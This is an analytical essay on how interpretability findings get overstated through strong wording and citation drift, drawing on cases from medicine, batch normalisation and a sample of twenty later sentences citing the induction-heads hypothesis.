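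Wang and colleagues examined parallel pathways at length. To check whether they had missed anything, they switched off all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output. The model's preference for that name fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads had taken over. They then looked for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, which would suggest that the circuit was incomplete. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads revealed little, but a search for the worst cases found differences of up to 87% of the model's original preference. They state in the introduction that the circuit fails the hardest tests, and mention "remaining gaps in our understanding" in the abstract.

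Lin and Liu nevertheless list the paper as having no test that could have counted against its claims. They may mean a narrower version of the parallel-pathway problem that other researchers raised in 2024, but Wang and colleagues could hardly have addressed it in 2022.

Huang and colleagues tested and rejected the assumption that Lin and Liu attribute to them, that single neurons stand for concepts. The idea came from the explanations Huang and colleagues were testing. To check it, they gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced one neuron's activation with its value from the same prompt about the year 2000, and looked at whether the answer became 2001. They found no task in which intervening on one neuron changed the model's behaviour in this way.

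These errors make the original researchers look less careful than they were, and a reader who relied on the audit would not learn about the test results that counted against their claims. The other seven descriptions may be accurate, and so may the count of papers with no dedicated section, because researchers seldom use that heading. But at least in these papers, much of what Lin and Liu want to see appears under headings such as "Completeness" and "Explanation Beyond Individual Neurons", so the count is better evidence of which headings researchers use than of whether they considered their assumptions.

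### Do insiders read the words correctly?

A broader defence is that insiders read such strong wording correctly, including "encodes" as shorthand. Writers often say "the circuit" simply because they have already introduced "a circuit", the phrase Wang and colleagues use in their title. Huang and colleagues distinguish information that a model has merely "encoded" from information that it has "used", so "encodes" is the more modest word.

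This defence accounts for some of the gaps in the pilot study. When Joshi and colleagues excused the 12 claims whose gap rested only on a definite article or a conventional verb, the share of claims with a gap fell from 53.5% to 47.0%. A more generous critic could excuse all 23 two-rung gaps, on the grounds that everyone understands "encodes" to mean "is decodable from". That would still leave the 76 one-rung gaps, or 41.1% of the claims. Most of those claims describe interventions, so this shorthand does not excuse them.

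Calling something "the circuit" is also harmless only if there is a single, stable circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly ran automatic circuit-finding methods on GPT-2 Small and two small Llama models. They resampled the data, paraphrased the prompts and changed the settings, then compared the connections in the resulting circuits. Small changes often produced very different circuits for the same task. With these methods, "the circuit" may mean only the circuit from one run, and a colleague who knows the convention would still not know how different the next one might be. The result doesn't apply directly to circuits that researchers traced by hand.

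Insiders may also interpret the terms differently from one another. Joshi and colleagues trace much of the vocabulary to neuroscience, where researchers have argued about it for years. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) warns neuroscientists against too readily calling information found in brain activity a representation, which implies that other parts of the brain use it. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) still describes a field where people use the term in different ways and have no unified framework.

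Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, gave 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers short descriptions of how a brain responds to stimuli and asked whether they would call the activity a representation. According to Richmond's (2023) commentary on the experiment, the scientists were generally not confident about the answer. Favela and Machery concluded that brain scientists should reform the concept or drop it. Richmond disagrees, and thinks their conclusion relies on an implausible assumption about how scientific concepts work. Even if Richmond is right, the scientists' uncertainty suggests that they have no settled convention for using the term. Interpretability researchers may agree more with each other, since their field is smaller and younger, and a similar survey could test this.

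Even if every specialist followed the same convention, it would not help people outside the field. A policymaker who reads that a model "encodes deception at layer 20" might reasonably conclude that engineers could delete the deception, even if the only evidence came from a probe. Joshi and colleagues cite cases where a probe detected a property accurately, but pushing the activations along the same direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

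Weaker verbs may not solve the problem either. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, found that people took even the standard cautious phrasing, "X is associated with an increased risk of Y", to mean that X causes Y. *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting* (2025) cites an experiment in which 63% of participants accepted a causal claim on correlational evidence alone. None of this research used interpretability findings, and readers may have firmer intuitions about health than about neural networks. But it suggests that some readers outside the field would read "is decodable from" much as they read "encodes".

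Cautious verbs can even make a strong conclusion more persuasive. *Hedges, mottes, and baileys* (2023) compared two versions of abstracts for fictional studies. One used causal language, and the other replaced it in three places with ambiguous terms, such as "predicts" for "causes". Both versions ended with the same policy advice, which made sense only if the relationship was causal. The ambiguous wording could make a study seem better and more relevant to policy. An interpretability abstract might have the same effect if it reported that deception "is decodable from" a layer and then recommended controlling deception at that layer.

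## How does citation turn a hypothesis into an accepted fact?

A reference at the end of a sentence can make a restatement of a claim look like evidence for it. When many papers restate the claim this way, it can become accepted as fact even though no experiment established it. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced this process for a single medical belief.

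### A belief about muscle disease

Inclusion body myositis is a disease that damages skeletal muscle. Many specialists believed that beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscle fibres and injures them. Greenberg, a neurologist, searched PubMed for English-language papers up to October 2007 and found 242 that discussed this belief. They contained 675 relevant citations: 636 supported the belief, 18 were neutral and 21 were critical.

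The experimental evidence was much less one-sided than the citations. Ten papers reported relevant data from patients' muscle. Four supported the belief, but all four came from one laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres.

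Greenberg identifies three kinds of distortion. One is citation bias, the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. The four supportive data papers received 94% of the 214 citations to data papers, or about 50 each, while the six critical ones received about two each. The laboratory that produced the supportive papers also produced two of the critical ones. Its members never cited the data in one of these, though they cited other data papers on beta amyloid 104 times.

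Amplification is the growth of a belief through citations to papers that contain no data on it. Greenberg measured it by counting citation paths, which are chains of citations from one paper to the next. If ten papers cite a review and the review cites four experiments, the belief gains 40 two-step paths without any new experiment. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 28 paths. About 95% of all paths ran through four review articles by a single research group.

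Invention, the creation of facts through citation, takes several forms. In the form Greenberg calls transmutation, citation alone turns a hypothesis into a fact. One team wrote that certain amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. Later authors cited the team's paper when stating as fact that the deposits come before the holes that form in patients' muscle fibres. Greenberg found 37 citations used to support some version of this claim, and nine of them were to papers that contained nothing about timing.

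Invention also includes diversion, in which an author cites real content but changes its meaning. One team found no beta amyloid in three of five patients and saw it in only a "few fibres" from the other two. Three later papers cited this result as confirming the belief.

Transmutation is the clearest case of unwarranted hardening. Citation bias is harder to catch because it can give readers a false picture of the evidence even when every citing sentence is accurate, so checking the references one by one would not reveal it.

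Greenberg studied why people believed the claim, not whether it was true. The study also doesn't show how common such distortions are, because Greenberg chose the case for its importance to patients rather than at random. But the distortions did reach funding decisions. Greenberg obtained nine successful grant proposals that discussed the belief, and eight contained citation bias or invention. Greenberg suggests that the belief may have been an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others hold it.

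### Five sentences about addiction

In 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics". They had examined the files of 39,946 hospital patients. Angry Bear's *The Risk of Opioid Addiction* reports that 11,882 patients had received at least one narcotic, and that there were four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, or about one for every 3,000 patients treated. The figures covered people in hospital, not people taking opioids at home for conditions such as back pain.

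In 2017 Pamela Leung and colleagues reported in the same journal that 608 articles had cited the letter. Inverse reports that 439 of them used it to support the safety of opioid prescriptions, and The Washington Times (2017) reports that 491 omitted that the patients were in hospital. At least 322 articles therefore did both. Some articles made the claim more certain as well as broader. CBS News quotes one that said pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

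The letter's title omits the hospital too, so an author who relied on the title alone would have made the most common mistake.

Some news coverage of Leung and colleagues' citation count contained similar errors. Inverse wrongly summarised the letter as being about patients with chronic pain. Leung and colleagues wrote that they "believe" the pattern of citations "contributed to" the opioid crisis by helping to calm prescribers' fears. WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* quotes that sentence, but first attributes to the same article the claim that misrepresentations of the letter "led to a dramatic increase" in prescribing. A count of citations can't establish either claim. Citations rose sharply after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1995, so the letter's popularity may have resulted partly from the boom in prescribing.

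### How often citing sentences are wrong

To measure how often ordinary citations go wrong, as opposed to the famous failures, researchers sample references and compare each citing sentence with its source. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled 28 such studies and estimated that 25.4% of references in medical journals had some error. They estimated that 11.9% had major errors, where the source does not support the claim at all, and 11.5% had minor errors.

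Baethge and Jergas (2025) updated their earlier estimate in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, which pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations (any citation of a source's content). They estimate that 16.9% of quotations contain an error (95% interval 14.1% to 20.0%) and that 8.0% contain a major one. In their example of a major error, an author made a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited a source that never mentioned the syndrome. Their example of a minor error is an author who wrote "42 patients" where the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

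Most of the fall between the two papers comes from a change in the counting, so it is not good evidence that accuracy improved. Authors cite the same reference 1.56 times on average, and many of the pooled studies reported only the number of references. Twenty-five errors are 25% of 100 references, but only 16% of the 156 sentences that cite them. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the 28 older studies per citing sentence, they got an error rate of 17.0%. They found no trend in accuracy since the 1980s.

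The new figure may be too low. Studies that supplied enough data to need no adjustment had an average error rate of 21.5%, compared with 12.7% for the adjusted ones. Baethge and Jergas also think the figure is more likely to be an underestimate than an overestimate.

Citations in psychology are about as inaccurate. *The problem of miscitation in psychological science* (Cobb, Crumly and colleagues, 2024) checked 3,347 citing claims in 89 articles from eight leading journals. It judged that 81.2% were accurate, 9.3% left out important nuances and 9.5% completely mischaracterised the earlier finding. Some claims lost nuance by extending a result from the population studied to a broader one.

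Some estimates are much higher. *Cognitive biases and research miscitations* puts the rate at 44.8% in a review of more than 1,400 papers, though differences in what counts as an error could account for much of the gap. More usefully, the review offers an explanation that doesn't assume laziness. People tend to remember the gist of a paper and forget the details, confuse one source with another, and find repeated claims more convincing. Someone who remembers only the gist would likely forget details such as "only in hospital patients" or "only in GPT-2 Small".

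None of these estimates comes from interpretability, and none measures how often tentative claims become confident ones, because they also count other errors, such as understating an effect or attributing it to the wrong paper.

### The telephone effect

Checking citations by hand is slow. In *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025) automated the process, using a collection of about 42 million full-text papers. They selected sentences that ended with a reference to a single source and appeared to give background. For each one, a classifier identified the sentences in the cited paper that stated results or conclusions. A model trained on human judgements then scored how closely the citing sentence matched each of them, from 1 for completely different information to 5 for the same information. Chen and colleagues kept the highest score, assuming that the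 citing author was referring to the best match. This produced about 13 million pairs of sentences, mostly with scores near 3.5.

Chen and colleagues then compared about 50,000 pairs of papers, matched by year and field, that cited the same claim from the same original. Only one paper in each pair also cited an intermediary, a third paper that itself cited the original. Fidelity to the original was 0.06 lower in the papers that also cited an intermediary, and it tended to be low where the intermediary's own fidelity was low. The researchers call this the telephone effect, after the game in which a whispered message changes as it passes from person to person.

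A difference of 0.06 is 1.5% of the scale's range, and no reader would notice it in a single sentence. It is a little larger relative to the spread of the scores, because most of them are close together. The variation that the main statistical model leaves unexplained has a standard deviation of about 0.26. If the matched papers vary by a similar amount, a randomly chosen citation from the intermediary group would score below one from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

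The table compares this gap with some of the differences in the main model, which covers all 13 million pairs.

| Difference between two citations | Difference in fidelity |
|---|---|
| Citing paper also cites an intermediary (matched pairs) | −0.06 |
| Cited paper is free to read | +0.024 |
| Both papers are in the same field | +0.029 |
| The papers share an author | +0.017 |
| Cited paper is ten years older | −0.07 |
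| Citing paper is in biology, not computer science | +0.206 |

The matched comparison is a quasi-experiment, because nobody assigned authors at random to use an intermediary. Chen and colleagues matched the papers on year and field, which leaves many other differences. For example, an author with a passing interest in a topic may be more likely both to cite a review of it and to paraphrase loosely. Citing an intermediary also doesn't prove that the author read it. If some claims are hard to fit into one sentence, the intermediary and the later paper could both score badly without one having influenced the other. Chen and colleagues write in their results that intermediaries "may contribute to" low fidelity, but in their abstract they write that they "establish" the effect.

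Low fidelity is also different from overstatement. A citing sentence can score lower because it restates a bold claim more cautiously or combines it with other findings. It can also score well while making a claim sound more certain than the original did, if it keeps the topic and most of the details.

In Chen and colleagues' example of high fidelity, the original paper reported that exposing a fetus to music and speech "is associated with" fewer autistic-like behaviours. The citing paper said that such exposure "might prevent" traits of autism. The pair scored 4.147 out of 5, even though the restatement moved from association to causation. Chen and colleagues caution that their score does not correspond to miscitation in the usual sense.

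Case studies give more direct evidence that authors rely on one another's accounts. *Telephone Games* traces the use of the inverse efficiency score, a measure that combines speed and accuracy in psychology experiments. Most researchers who used the score had trusted earlier users' assessments instead of checking the primary sources. Some credited it to the wrong papers, and others justified it by citing papers that did not support it.

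### Why batch normalisation works

Machine learning has a well-documented example of its own. In 2015 two Google researchers introduced batch normalisation, a technique that made neural networks much faster to train. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier in one fourteenth of the training steps. During training, a network processes examples in small batches. For each activation *x*, batch normalisation subtracts the batch's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a scale γ and a shift β that the network learns:

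*x̂* = (*x* − μ) / √(σ² + ε), *y* = γ*x̂* + β

Here σ² is the batch's variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Ioffe and Szegedy also offered an explanation. When training changes the early layers of a network, the inputs to the later layers change too, so the later layers have to keep adapting. They called this internal covariate shift and argued that batch normalisation speeds up training by reducing it. In the body of the paper they were sometimes cautious, writing that they "expect" normalised inputs to speed up training. The abstract leaves out this caution, and the title, *Batch Normalization: Accelerating Deep Network Training by Reducing Internal Covariate Shift*, presents the explanation as part of the result.

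Other researchers soon treated Ioffe and Szegedy's hypothesis as settled. Within about a year, *Normalization Propagation* (2016), which proposed a rival technique, credited them with having "identified an important problem". In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) quote another paper that calls it "well-known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to optimise. They use the case as an example of speculation presented as explanation. Ioffe and Szegedy never specified how to measure the change in the inputs, so it was unclear what would count as evidence against the hypothesis. Lipton and Steinhardt admit to the same fault in their own papers, and recall being reluctant to label a core part of an argument as speculative.

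In the same year, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation directly in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*. They added random noise after each batch normalisation layer in an image classifier, changing the noise's mean and variance at every step. This made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without normalisation. If batch normalisation helped by stabilising inputs, the noise should have removed the benefit. But the noisy network trained almost as well as the ordinary normalised one, and much better than the network without normalisation.

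"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" also tested a broader definition of internal covariate shift, based on how much the ideal adjustment to one layer changes when the layers before it are updated. By that measure, networks with batch normalisation often had more shift than networks without it.

In *Understanding Batch Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) asked which of the technique's benefits produce the others. Their 110-layer network could not learn without normalisation until they cut the learning rate, the size of each training step, from 0.1 to 0.0001. When they trained the normalised network at the same rate, it did no better than the unnormalised one. They concluded that the technique helps mainly by making large steps safe. They describe Ioffe and Szegedy as hypothesising that the technique "may alleviate" the shift, a hedge that makes the citation more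 cautious than the original abstract.

The explanation that replaced the old one is also disputed. Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation smooths the loss landscape, so that the best direction for the next step changes less abruptly. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports no evidence that it makes the landscape smoother along the path that training takes. That result is for training on the whole dataset at once, which people don't normally do, so it limits the smoothing explanation but doesn't refute it.

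Eight years after these tests, authors still treat the original explanation differently. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) mentions the challenge to it. The main text of *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) introduces batch normalisation as a way to resolve internal covariate shift. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) cites Santurkar and colleagues for benefits "beyond distributional stability", as if they had added to the original explanation. But they argued that stability has little to do with batch normalisation's success, so this citation looks much like Greenberg's diversion.

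The mistaken explanation did engineers little harm, because batch normalisation works whatever the reason. That may be why it lasted. A mistaken explanation does more harm in interpretability research, where the explanation is often the main result.

### What to expect in interpretability

Interpretability's publishing habits should help a little. Most papers are free to read, and because the field is young, authors mostly cite recent work by people who use the same methods. In Chen and colleagues' model, a citation to a paper that is free to read, in the same field and five years more recent would score about 0.09 higher than one with none of these advantages. But computer science citations score lower than biology citations by more than twice that amount. Some of that gap may be an artefact, because the classifier that picks out findings was trained on medical and biological abstracts and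 may do worse on papers about neural networks.

The advantages of being close to the research also disappear when people outside the field cite a claim. A lawyer or policy analyst who cites a circuit paper is probably more likely than an interpretability researcher to depend on a survey.

A review article can accurately restate every paper it cites but leave out papers with conflicting results, and the fidelity score can't detect the omission. Reviews had the highest fidelity of any publication type in Chen and colleagues' data, yet nearly all the citation paths in Greenberg's network ran through four reviews. In a small field, where many newcomers start from the same few reviews, one omission could affect a large share of later papers.

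Some interpretability results first appear as blog or forum posts. Greenberg describes how claims entered the medical literature through a "back door" when authors listed conference abstracts as if they were full papers, which gave readers the impression that the methods and data had been peer reviewed. A reference to a forum post can mislead in the same way if it looks like any other entry in the bibliography. Unlike conference abstracts, posts let critics reply directly underneath, but those objections help only if the citing author reads them and passes them on.

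Strong titles probably raise the risk, though the evidence is only two cases, both studied because they went wrong. The opioid letter's title lacked the qualifier that most citing authors later omitted, and the batch normalisation paper's title contained the explanation that later tests undermined. If an interpretability paper's title names a mechanism but not the model, citing authors may omit the model too, particularly if they are working from a list of search results.

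Researchers can't infer a rate for interpretability from rates in medicine or psychology, but they could apply Greenberg's method to a single interpretability finding, such as the claim that attention heads called induction heads explain how models learn from examples in a prompt. The method requires only a well-defined claim and the papers that cite it.

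## What happened to the claim that induction heads explain in-context learning?

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, suggested that induction heads, a kind of attention head, might account for much of the in-context learning in language models. The claim makes a good test case because the paper hedged it carefully.

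### What Olsson and colleagues claimed

An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and must predict the token after the second "cat". An attention head in an earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" is marked as following "cat". The induction head, in a later layer, looks back from the second "cat" for a token marked this way, finds "sat" and makes it more likely to come next. The same steps then produce "on the mat". In general, if A has been followed by B, the two heads respond to another A by predicting B.

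In-context learning is a model's ability to use the information in its prompt without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues point out that researchers use the term in two ways. Many follow the 2020 paper on OpenAI's model GPT-3 and mean few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues meant something else, that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones. They measured this with the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

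score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

They averaged the score over many texts. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 20% at position 50 and 30% at position 500, its losses are 1.61 and 1.20, so its score is 1.20 − 1.61 = −0.41. A more negative score means more in-context learning.

The abstract offers only "preliminary and indirect evidence" and words the hypothesis cautiously: in large transformers, induction heads "might constitute" the mechanism behind most in-context learning. It also gives the later-token definition in brackets. For small attention-only models, which lack the other blocks (MLPs) of an ordinary transformer, Olsson and colleagues report "strong, causal evidence". For larger models with MLPs they report only "correlational evidence". They had six lines of evidence, drawn from 34 models:

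- **Timing.** In-context learning improves abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and induction heads form in the same window.
- **Changed architecture.** When the researchers altered the models in ways that shifted when induction heads could form, the improvement in in-context learning shifted too.
- **Ablation.** Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning.
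- **Examples.** Some heads that copy literal sequences also do more abstract things, such as matching words across a translation.
- **Plausibility.** The copying mechanism in small models could be adapted to match tokens that are merely similar.
- **Continuity.** Measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones, so the simplest explanation is that both use the same mechanism.

Olsson and colleagues also graded their evidence in a table, which gives a careful reader nearly everything needed to cite the paper accurately.

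| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence was weakest for the most interesting claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. That evidence was correlational, so something else that forms at the same point in training could be responsible for the improvement. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge this, call their results "only the beginnings of evidence", and say they want to establish a norm of reporting such evidence even when it isn't conclusive.

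One heading in the paper omits the "might" and introduces the six arguments as showing that induction heads "are the mechanism for the majority of in-context learning".

### Twenty citing sentences

In 20 sentences from later papers citing the claim, ten keep the original hedging or an equivalent limit, five weaken it and five drop it. The sentences come from 13 full-text searches of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026, with results ranked by relevance and one sentence taken from each paper. The counts can't be used to estimate how often papers overstate the claim, because the sample isn't random and some searches used the claim's own strong wording, which may have favoured papers that overstate it.

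Most of the ten sentences that keep the hedge present the claim as a hypothesis. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use the word "hypothesized", as do Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. *FlexModel* (2023) uses "theorize", and *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) uses "posits". Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, write that induction heads "may be critical". Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, mention "initial evidence" that the heads "might be" an underlying mechanism. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, repeat "might constitute", and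 *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) presents new evidence "supporting the hypothesis". The other two have no hedging word but stay within the evidence. Barez and colleagues limit their causal claim to "the attention-only model", and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports only that the heads emerge "coinciding with a sharp increase" in in-context learning.

The five sentences with weakened hedges still present the claim as somebody's view, but the view sounds firmer than the original. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) says that Olsson and colleagues "maintain" that the heads are "primarily responsible" for in-context learning. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) says that they "attributed this ability to" induction heads. Two surveys describe the heads as "assumed critical" (*Towards Uncovering How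 Large Language Model Works*, 2024) and "believed to be critical" (*Large Language Model Safety*, 2024). *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) says that Olsson and colleagues "argue that these heads are the primary mechanism", and its next sentence begins "This finding", which could refer to either the argument or the evidence for it.

The remaining five state the claim as a result. The earliest, *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022), first appeared nine months after the original and states that "induction heads drive the ability of in-context learning". *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) credits Olsson and colleagues with identifying heads "enabling few-shot generalization", and *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) credits them with evidence that the heads "are a primary mechanism". *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads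 in In-Context Learning* (2025) states that ablating the heads "wipes out most in-context learning", but doesn't mention that the ablations were on small models. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) uses the claim to explain why companion chatbots seem to adapt to their users. It says Olsson and colleagues "located this mechanism directly inside trained models", but adds that the ablations were in smaller models.

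Other readers would sort some of these differently. For example, "argue that these heads are the primary mechanism" might count as faithful because it is close to the heading in the original paper. Using only one sentence from each paper also affects the sorting. Yin and Steinhardt write "hypothesized" in their introduction, but in the next section they describe Olsson and colleagues as having studied induction heads "as the mechanism behind ICL" (in-context learning).

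Five of the eight sentences from 2022 to 2024 keep the hedge, compared with five of the twelve from 2025 and 2026, but the numbers are too small to show a trend. The paper on repetition neurons drops the hedge even though it studies induction heads, so the omission is not limited to outsiders. The title of the cited paper makes no claim, unlike the titles of the opioid letter and the batch normalisation paper, so a neutral title is evidently not enough to preserve a hedge.

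### The same hedges on a wider claim

A citation can also widen the claim while keeping every hedge, if it uses "in-context learning" in the other sense. Smolensky and colleagues introduce the term through GPT-3, which "could solve new tasks from a few examples in the prompt". They then report the hypothesis that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning, and describe the evidence as indirect. Both statements are accurate, but a reader who has just learned that in-context learning means picking up tasks from examples will assume that the hypothesis is about that ability.

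Predicting later tokens and answering few-shot prompts can require quite different things. Copying helps a model to predict later tokens because names and phrases recur. In the text that Şahin and colleagues used for training, 31.7% of tokens completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same context. But in their example of a few-shot prompt, "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", the answer, "Cairo", isn't in the prompt, so literal copying can't produce it. Evidence that copying improves predictions of later tokens therefore does little to explain how a model gets to "Cairo".

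Readers can detect this change only by checking how each paper defines "in-context learning", not by comparing the wording of the citing sentence with the original. For example, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* credits the GPT-3 paper with first observing in-context learning, then says that Olsson and colleagues explained "this ability". A review outside the sample, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), goes further and states that a model's ability to learn new tasks from a prompt "can be explained mechanistically" through circuits such as induction heads.

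Some authors do report what Olsson and colleagues meant by "in-context learning". Crosbie and Shutova give the original definition and explain that they will use few-shot accuracy instead. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) also defines the term as better prediction of later tokens when it describes Olsson and colleagues' work.

Olsson and colleagues are partly responsible for the confusion. They wrote that the two kinds of in-context learning are correlated on average, described repeating a sequence as a simple form of few-shot learning, and included a couple of few-shot examples. Authors who read them as saying something about few-shot learning had some basis for it, although Olsson and colleagues mostly measured something else.

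The meaning of "induction head" has also changed. A LessWrong forum post, *some common confusion about induction heads*, distinguishes two definitions. In an earlier Anthropic paper, an induction head was part of a specific two-head circuit in a two-layer model. Olsson and colleagues instead counted any head that copies in the right way on repeated random tokens, whatever its mechanism. Authors often describe the two-head circuit and then report that "induction heads" may explain most in-context learning, as if researchers had found that circuit in large models. *Agentic Large Language Models* does this, even though its sentence about the evidence is one of the most careful in the sample. A head that copies random tokens may also do something quite different with ordinary text, which gives it more information to use.

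### A summary on the web

Many people will read the claim in a summary instead of a paper. One web page with the same title as the original paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, opens with a "pitch" that the paper "provides strong evidence that these circuits are a primary mechanism" for in-context learning.

The page has no byline or statement of whether a machine wrote it. Some details suggest that one did, such as a note that the optimiser settings are "Missing from provided excerpt", which sounds like a language model working from part of the text. But a person could have written or edited any of it.

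The original abstract uses the phrase "strong evidence" only for small attention-only models, but the pitch applies it to transformers in general. On the other hand, "a primary mechanism" is arguably a weaker claim than "the mechanism for the majority".

The limits reappear further down. The next paragraph calls induction heads a "major (and possibly dominant)" mechanism and gives the later-token definition. A later section describes the evidence for large models as "Suggestive but not conclusive", and another covers confounding. Readers will get a fairly accurate idea of the paper from the whole page, but not from the pitch alone. One page can't show how common this is, and this one isn't an authoritative source on induction heads.

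### Testing the few-shot version

Yin and Steinhardt tested whether induction heads drive few-shot learning in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, the attention heads that carry function vectors. A function vector is a pattern of activations that represents a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding it to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without examples.

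To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt gave a model examples with shuffled answers, which no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Heads that produced a larger rise received a higher function-vector score.

Next they ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads, starting with those that scored highest as induction heads or as function-vector heads. They replaced each ablated head's output with an average, then gave the model ten examples of a task and a new question. They had not used any of the 19 tasks to pick out the function-vector heads.

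Yin and Steinhardt first found that ablating induction heads reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads, but less than ablating function-vector heads. But a head that scores highly as one type tends to score fairly highly as the other, so some of the damage might have come from heads that perform both functions. They therefore repeated the test without ablating the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, ablating induction heads then did about as little harm as ablating random ones. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage. The difference between the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally.

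The results were different for the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used. In models with more than 345 million weights, ablating induction heads harmed the prediction of later tokens more than ablating function-vector heads did, though this difference shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers therefore arises because they use "in-context learning" to name two different abilities. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained three models with up to 3 billion weights in different ways and found the same split in all three. The two models that reused layers or started from copied layers relied on induction heads more than the ordinary model did, so the balance between the two kinds of head also depends on how a model is built.

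Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. They speculate that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. The order of events is consistent with that idea but can't establish it.

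Şahin and colleagues came closer to testing it by changing how models were trained. They trained one model with a billion weights in the usual way, and another that was not trained to predict tokens it could have copied from earlier in the context. The second model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower. On 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. It did better than the ordinary model, by 22.1% to 15.1%, when none of the examples had the same answer as the question being tested. Function-vector heads still developed. Some induction heads survived, so the experiment doesn't show that models don't need them, and the main comparison used only one training run of each kind. But the results make it hard to argue that few-shot learning depends on strong copying.

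Crosbie and Shutova provide the best evidence that induction heads do matter for in-context learning. They ablated the top 3% of induction heads in Llama-3-8B and asked it to recognise repeating patterns of letters from ten examples. Accuracy fell from 91.3% to 51.5%, where guessing would score 50%. Ablating random heads lowered it only to 79.7%. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that such results come from heads that do both jobs, which Crosbie and Shutova did not separate. That may be right, but accuracy still fell to 58.7% when Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place and blocked only the attention pattern that induction uses. The task may explain part of the disagreement, because its answers were the made-up labels "Foo" and "Bar", which a copying mechanism could take from the prompt.

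### What the tests refute

The tests are strong evidence against the claim that induction heads are the main mechanism of few-shot learning in models with billions of weights. Yin and Steinhardt call this the "prevailing view" and cite Olsson and colleagues for it, but it came at least as much from later readers, who applied the hypothesis to a different ability. Yin and Steinhardt also make a small citation error when they write that Olsson and colleagues studied models with one to three layers, because the study included larger models too.

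The original hypothesis, about later tokens in large models, is still open. Yin and Steinhardt's results give it some support, but induction heads could matter more than function-vector heads without accounting for most of the improvement. The largest model tested had 7 billion weights, so the results are also limited evidence about today's leading systems.

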